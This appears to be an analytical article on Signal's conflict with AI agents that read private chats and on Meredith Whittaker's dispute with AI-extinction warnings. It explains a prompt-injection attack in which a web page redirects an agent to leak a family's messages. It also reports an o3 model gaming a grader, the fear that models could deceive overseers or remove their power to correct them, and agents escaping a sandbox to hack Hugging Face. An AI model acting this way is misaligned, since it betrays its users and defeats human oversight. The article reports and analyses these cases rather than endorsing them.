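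In this example, nobody has broken Signal's encryption and the agent's owner agreed to the access, so Whittaker called the access "a kind of a backdoor". Encryption never protected people from those they write to, since any relative could take a screenshot and pass it on. But a relative has to decide to do that, whereas an agent may read everything routinely, and the sister may not know it is there.

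The agent also gives attackers a new way in. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page treats them as if they came from its user. For example, a page selling tents could contain hidden instructions to send the family's messages to a stranger. This attack could work because the agent can read private messages, visit pages written by strangers and send information out. Each ability would be much less dangerous without the others.

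Whittaker told Nolan in November 2025 that agents were an "existential threat" to secure messaging apps like Signal. She also said that "no one wants AI in their messaging app". That was an exaggeration, since Nolan describes consumer demand as mixed, with some interest in translation and summaries. In January 2026 she repeated the warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and in an essay for *The Economist* she accused the makers of operating systems of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

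### Signal's block and the companies' replies

Signal has also acted on the warning. In 2025 it blocked Recall, a Windows feature that stores regular screenshots of what a user does. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, announced on 20 November that the app would also block the assistants in Apple's iOS 27 and, where it could detect them, those on Android phones. The protection is on by default, and on an iPhone it stops users from taking screenshots of their own chats unless they turn it off. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed it on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, as "a useful new barrier".

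Whittaker admitted that the barrier was incomplete. An agent might still find messages in a phone's files, and Signal could not yet offer the protection on Apple's computers. Because the companies had documented so little, Signal's engineers had spent months investigating how the assistants obtained data. She asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for better documentation and a simple way for developers to block all AI access to an app.

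The companies' main answer is that users decide what an agent may see. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Apple added a list of apps that its new assistant, Siri AI, may not read, a change the EFF had asked for. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (anoni.net community, 2026) adds that the assistant stops analysing the screen while an excluded app is open. Google's controls are looser. That article's Chinese edition, *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定*, explains that Google's Gemini assistant cannot connect to Signal directly but can read notifications if the user has turned on a setting that Gemini also needs to set timers. Users can turn off screen reading only for all apps at once.

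Permissions protect a person's own secrets reasonably well but work less well in a group, because a sister can exclude Signal on her phone while her brother leaves his assistant free to read the same chat. Signal's default is better here, since it protects the chat on both phones if neither of them changes a setting. However, someone who excludes a messaging app can no longer ask Siri AI to read messages aloud or answer them, which matters most to people who have trouble using a screen.

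Processing requests on the phone would keep the family's messages away from the agent's maker. Whittaker said in *Open Source* that large language models were too big for this. That is too sweeping, because phones can already run small ones, but the most capable models still need a data centre. Apple handles some requests on the phone and others on its own servers, and does not show the user which. The EFF wants an option to keep everything on the phone, like the one Samsung offers.

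For requests that leave the phone, companies propose isolation, also called confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a server processes the data and the server's operator is not supposed to be able to see it. Whittaker objects that this lets the provider decide how much privacy people get. She also calls it misleading for WhatsApp to describe such a system as end-to-end encrypted, since WhatsApp's own server then counts as one of the "ends". But Signal has used a similar sealed environment since 2017 to match users' contacts, so she can hardly object to the technology itself. Her better argument is that Signal publishes its code for outsiders to check and uses the method for contact lists, which reveal less than whole conversations.

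Neither local processing nor isolation stops prompt injection, because an agent can follow a stranger's instructions wherever it runs. Limiting what the agent can read and send would help more, but would also make it less useful.

Meta told users that its assistant in WhatsApp cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it, according to Nolan. That addresses the concern about the assistant, but Meta also offers a separate agent, Muse. Whittaker says agents like Muse often gain access through accessibility settings, which are meant to help people with disabilities use their devices. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, mentions recent reports that Muse had accessed Signal conversations. Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Smalley on Signal's screenshot block, and Apple did not immediately respond. Whittaker was nevertheless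 "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple had begun to discuss with Signal how their assistants should treat private apps.

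## The dispute over existential risk

Whittaker rejects the idea that AI is an existential threat to humanity, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. She does, however, call AI agents an existential threat to private messaging. Since 2023 she has argued that warnings of extinction have no scientific basis, and that they suit large companies because they concern the future and don't interfere with current business. She has also said that the executives who signed such warnings could have stopped the work themselves, and that the real danger is powerful institutions using AI carelessly. She usually makes these claims together, but each depends on different evidence.

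### Geoffrey Hinton and the 2023 letters

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google in May 2023 to warn that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and destroy humanity. That week, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker called his publicity an "autumn-years redemption tour". She contrasted him with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team. Google forced Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and forced Mitchell out soon afterwards. Whittaker said Hinton had supported neither them nor the staff who organised against Project Maven. She argued that people who keep quiet when a company punishes its critics tacitly endorse the punishment.

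Hinton had already said on CNN, when asked about Gebru, that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own and that it was easier to speak out after leaving a company. Whittaker replied that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, such as disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She suggested that Hinton, with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups, feared superintelligence because nothing else about AI threatened him.

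Whittaker and Hinton used "existential" in different senses. Whittaker meant a threat to a person's life or livelihood, which software errors like the one that cut home care in Arkansas can pose. Hinton meant a threat to everyone that would leave nobody to correct it. Neither point refutes the other, and Hinton's conduct at Google has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

Two open letters widened the argument that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed it.

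Whittaker signed neither letter. In a 2023 interview, she said she did not think the letters were in good faith, because the signatories could "unplug the data centres" or become whistleblowers. She said that acting on Gebru's warnings would mean changing how the companies work, whereas acting on Hinton's meant that "you sit around a table at Davos and feel scared". In June 2023, Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that she put more hope in privacy law and organised labour. Her examples included the Hollywood writers and actors who wanted to limit AI in their workplaces.

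### The Chinese ship

Whittaker returned to the subject in a BBC interview in October 2026. *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (Mohan, 2026), the Portuguese version, reports that she called the risk "very real" but said it had nothing to do with the stories that alarmist boys tell. The Serbian version is titled *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (BBC, 2026), which means that the real threat is careless use of AI, not AI itself. In 2023 she had spoken mostly about discrimination and corporate control, but her main example was now a possible war between nuclear powers. This brings her closer to the people she criticises than her tone suggests.

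The example came from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described an intelligence report from that spring, during the US war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, as relayed in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

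The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report, found the mistake and called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst found the mistake, but this appears to be a misreading of CNN. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's original passage.

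This is good evidence of careless use. One person let a chatbot do the analysis and the writing, and nobody seems to have checked the result until aircraft were flying. Officials also told CNN, according to The Jerusalem Post, that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

The story is weaker evidence for Whittaker's statement that the US almost went to war with China, because that judgement came from one anonymous source. Boarding the ship could have led to fighting, or only to a diplomatic protest. CNN could not identify the cargo, and the Pentagon declined to comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately respond.

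Another case from the same war shows how hard it is to decide what to blame. A US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, and critics quickly suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. These accounts support Whittaker's emphasis on institutions, but they also mean that restricting AI might not have prevented the strike.

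Whittaker also used the ship example to argue to the BBC that a system that supplies false intelligence cannot be superintelligent by any standard. This chatbot is not superintelligent, but Hinton's warning was about future systems. AI's abilities are also very uneven, and a model that makes a gross error about a cargo can still do advanced mathematics.

### Capability and takeover

In 2023 Whittaker based part of her case on consciousness, telling Fast Company there was no evidence that large models had a "spark" of it. In June 2026 she was still stressing that chatbots are not sentient, according to The Next Web. She may well be right, but the main argument that AI could take over does not require it to be conscious, just as a chess program does not need to be conscious to win.

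Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a version of that argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The problem he described starts with how companies train models. A model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score only approximates the real help that developers want, so if fooling the grader scores higher than doing the work, training teaches the model to fool the grader.

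Models already do this. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported that when asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 model found and submitted the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated. This trick is harmless in a test, but the fear is that more capable models will find tricks that people cannot detect, and that a system acting in the world could protect its score by deceiving its overseers or removing their power to correct it.

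For this to happen, AI would have to become far more capable than it was when Whittaker called superintelligence a "sci-fi fantasy". It has since become much more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. METR measures progress by how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

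These results are much weaker evidence about takeover. METR's tasks largely involve software, and completing a mathematical proof doesn't require overcoming an opponent. To take control, a system would need to acquire resources and keep them while people tried to stop it. It would also need aims that conflicted with theirs and that training had failed to remove. Takeover remains a forecast because no measurement shows how likely this combination is.

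An incident in July 2026 gives the forecast some support. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) calls it a tangible example of how AI can go rogue. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) instead blames OpenAI for removing guardrails and using a faulty sandbox. Both explanations are probably right. The agents broke out of the limits their developers had set, as Christiano's side would expect, and the company's carelessness made it easy, as Whittaker's side would expect.

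Whittaker's practical answer in 2023 was that people can still unplug the servers. That works if they notice the problem in time and whoever controls the servers is willing to switch them off. Her own account of the industry gives reason to doubt they would be willing. She told Context that a handful of companies had "arguably more power than many nation states", and companies that powerful can resist an order to shut down a profitable system.

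Whittaker's phrase "no scientific basis" fits the numerical estimates of the risk fairly well, because they are personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. The phrase is too strong for the underlying concern, which starts from a fault that researchers have observed in training and from measured gains in capability.

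### Whom the warnings serve

Whittaker's claim that warnings about existential risk are convenient for AI companies is not an argument against the risk itself, because a convenient warning can still be true. Samrat X and Sharma accept that AI executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. Whittaker's claim does matter for policy, because governments that listen to executives about future systems may neglect what the same companies are doing now.

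The claim was plausible in 2023, when the warnings made the companies' products sound powerful and Whittaker could say that they "project everything into the far future". The predicted dates have since moved much closer. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

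Company interest does not explain Coxon's behaviour well. According to Forlini, he gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before an expected stock market listing. But he did not do everything Whittaker had asked of insiders in 2023. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that he offered no "actual proof and receipts", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had not revealed any non-public information about either company. Three years earlier, Whittaker had praised researchers studying present harms for "piling up the receipts".

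The executives fit her claim better. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Agreeing with an essay requires almost nothing of a company, and the companies went on releasing stronger models that autumn.

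Other people have used the same warnings against the companies. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, a state counterpart to the ban the FTC enforces. The nonprofits may well lose, since a court would have to stop this work on the basis of a disputed forecast. Even so, Whittaker was wrong to assume fear of extinction would always leave the status quo untouched.

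### Whether the signatories could have stopped

In her charge of hypocrisy, Whittaker treats the two 2023 letters as if the same people had signed them for the same purpose. The March letter called for a pause, but most of its signers had no power to order one. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who did have that power, signed only the May statement, which did not call for a pause.

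The charge is also in tension with her view that a board would fire a chief executive who gave up billions on moral grounds. If she is right, the board would probably also fire an executive who unplugged the data centres, and a successor would plug them back in. Meanwhile, a rival could take the customers. Executives could still resign, publish what they know, or support laws that bind every company including their own, and it is fairer to judge them on whether they do.

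The events of September 2026 strengthen the charge. Once the leaders of four competing companies had all said that development should slow, fear of one another was a weaker excuse for continuing. They could still point to Chinese developers. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break competition law without government approval, but the companies could ask for that approval.

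### Present harms and future ones

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that the technology world was too busy imagining doomsday to notice a real danger. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, so it probably reached many more people than the story of the ship, but this does not show that it took attention from that story. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. However, the experiments measured only public opinion. Legislators have limited time, so a bill on superintelligence could still displace one on privacy.

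It may help more to ask whether the same controls would work for both kinds of danger. The ship and the Hugging Face hack make a useful comparison:

| Control | The ship | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| People must verify an AI finding before anyone acts on it | Would help, since a late check stopped the boarding | Little use, since nobody was acting on a finding |
| Security standards for testing models | Little use, since the analyst was using a working product | Would help, since the sandbox was faulty |
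| Limits on collecting personal data | Little use, since the chatbot drew on government intelligence | Little use |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Would help, since CNN's sources spoke only anonymously | Would help, since staff may be first to know of weak testing |
| Licences for the most advanced models | Would help only if they covered military use | Would help if they covered internal testing |

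The clearest common ground is protection for whistleblowers, which Whittaker proposed to Congress in 2019. Privacy law does little in either case, although it addresses other harms she cares about. She told Context that limiting data collection could deprive AI models of their raw material. That argument is less convincing now that companies train models heavily on tasks a computer can score, which require little personal data.

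Some controls would help one cause but harm the other. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* describes industry insiders who want enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence. A licence that only the richest companies can afford would increase the concentration that Whittaker opposes. The conflict over privacy is harder. Constantin reports that Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's co-founder, says AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance". Companies can monitor chatbot conversations to spot requests for help with a weapon, but a company that is unable to read them, like Marlinspike's Confer, cannot do this.

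The two sides come closest on what employees should do. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading labs. Coxon asked researchers who stayed to consider demanding "different conditions". Whittaker had told Fast Company in 2023 that leaving first was easier but no more effective, and that workers have the most power when they refuse together. Judging by Project Maven, collective refusal can end a single contract. Stopping work on a company's main product would be a much larger demand, and many of the employees making that demand would put their own shares at risk.
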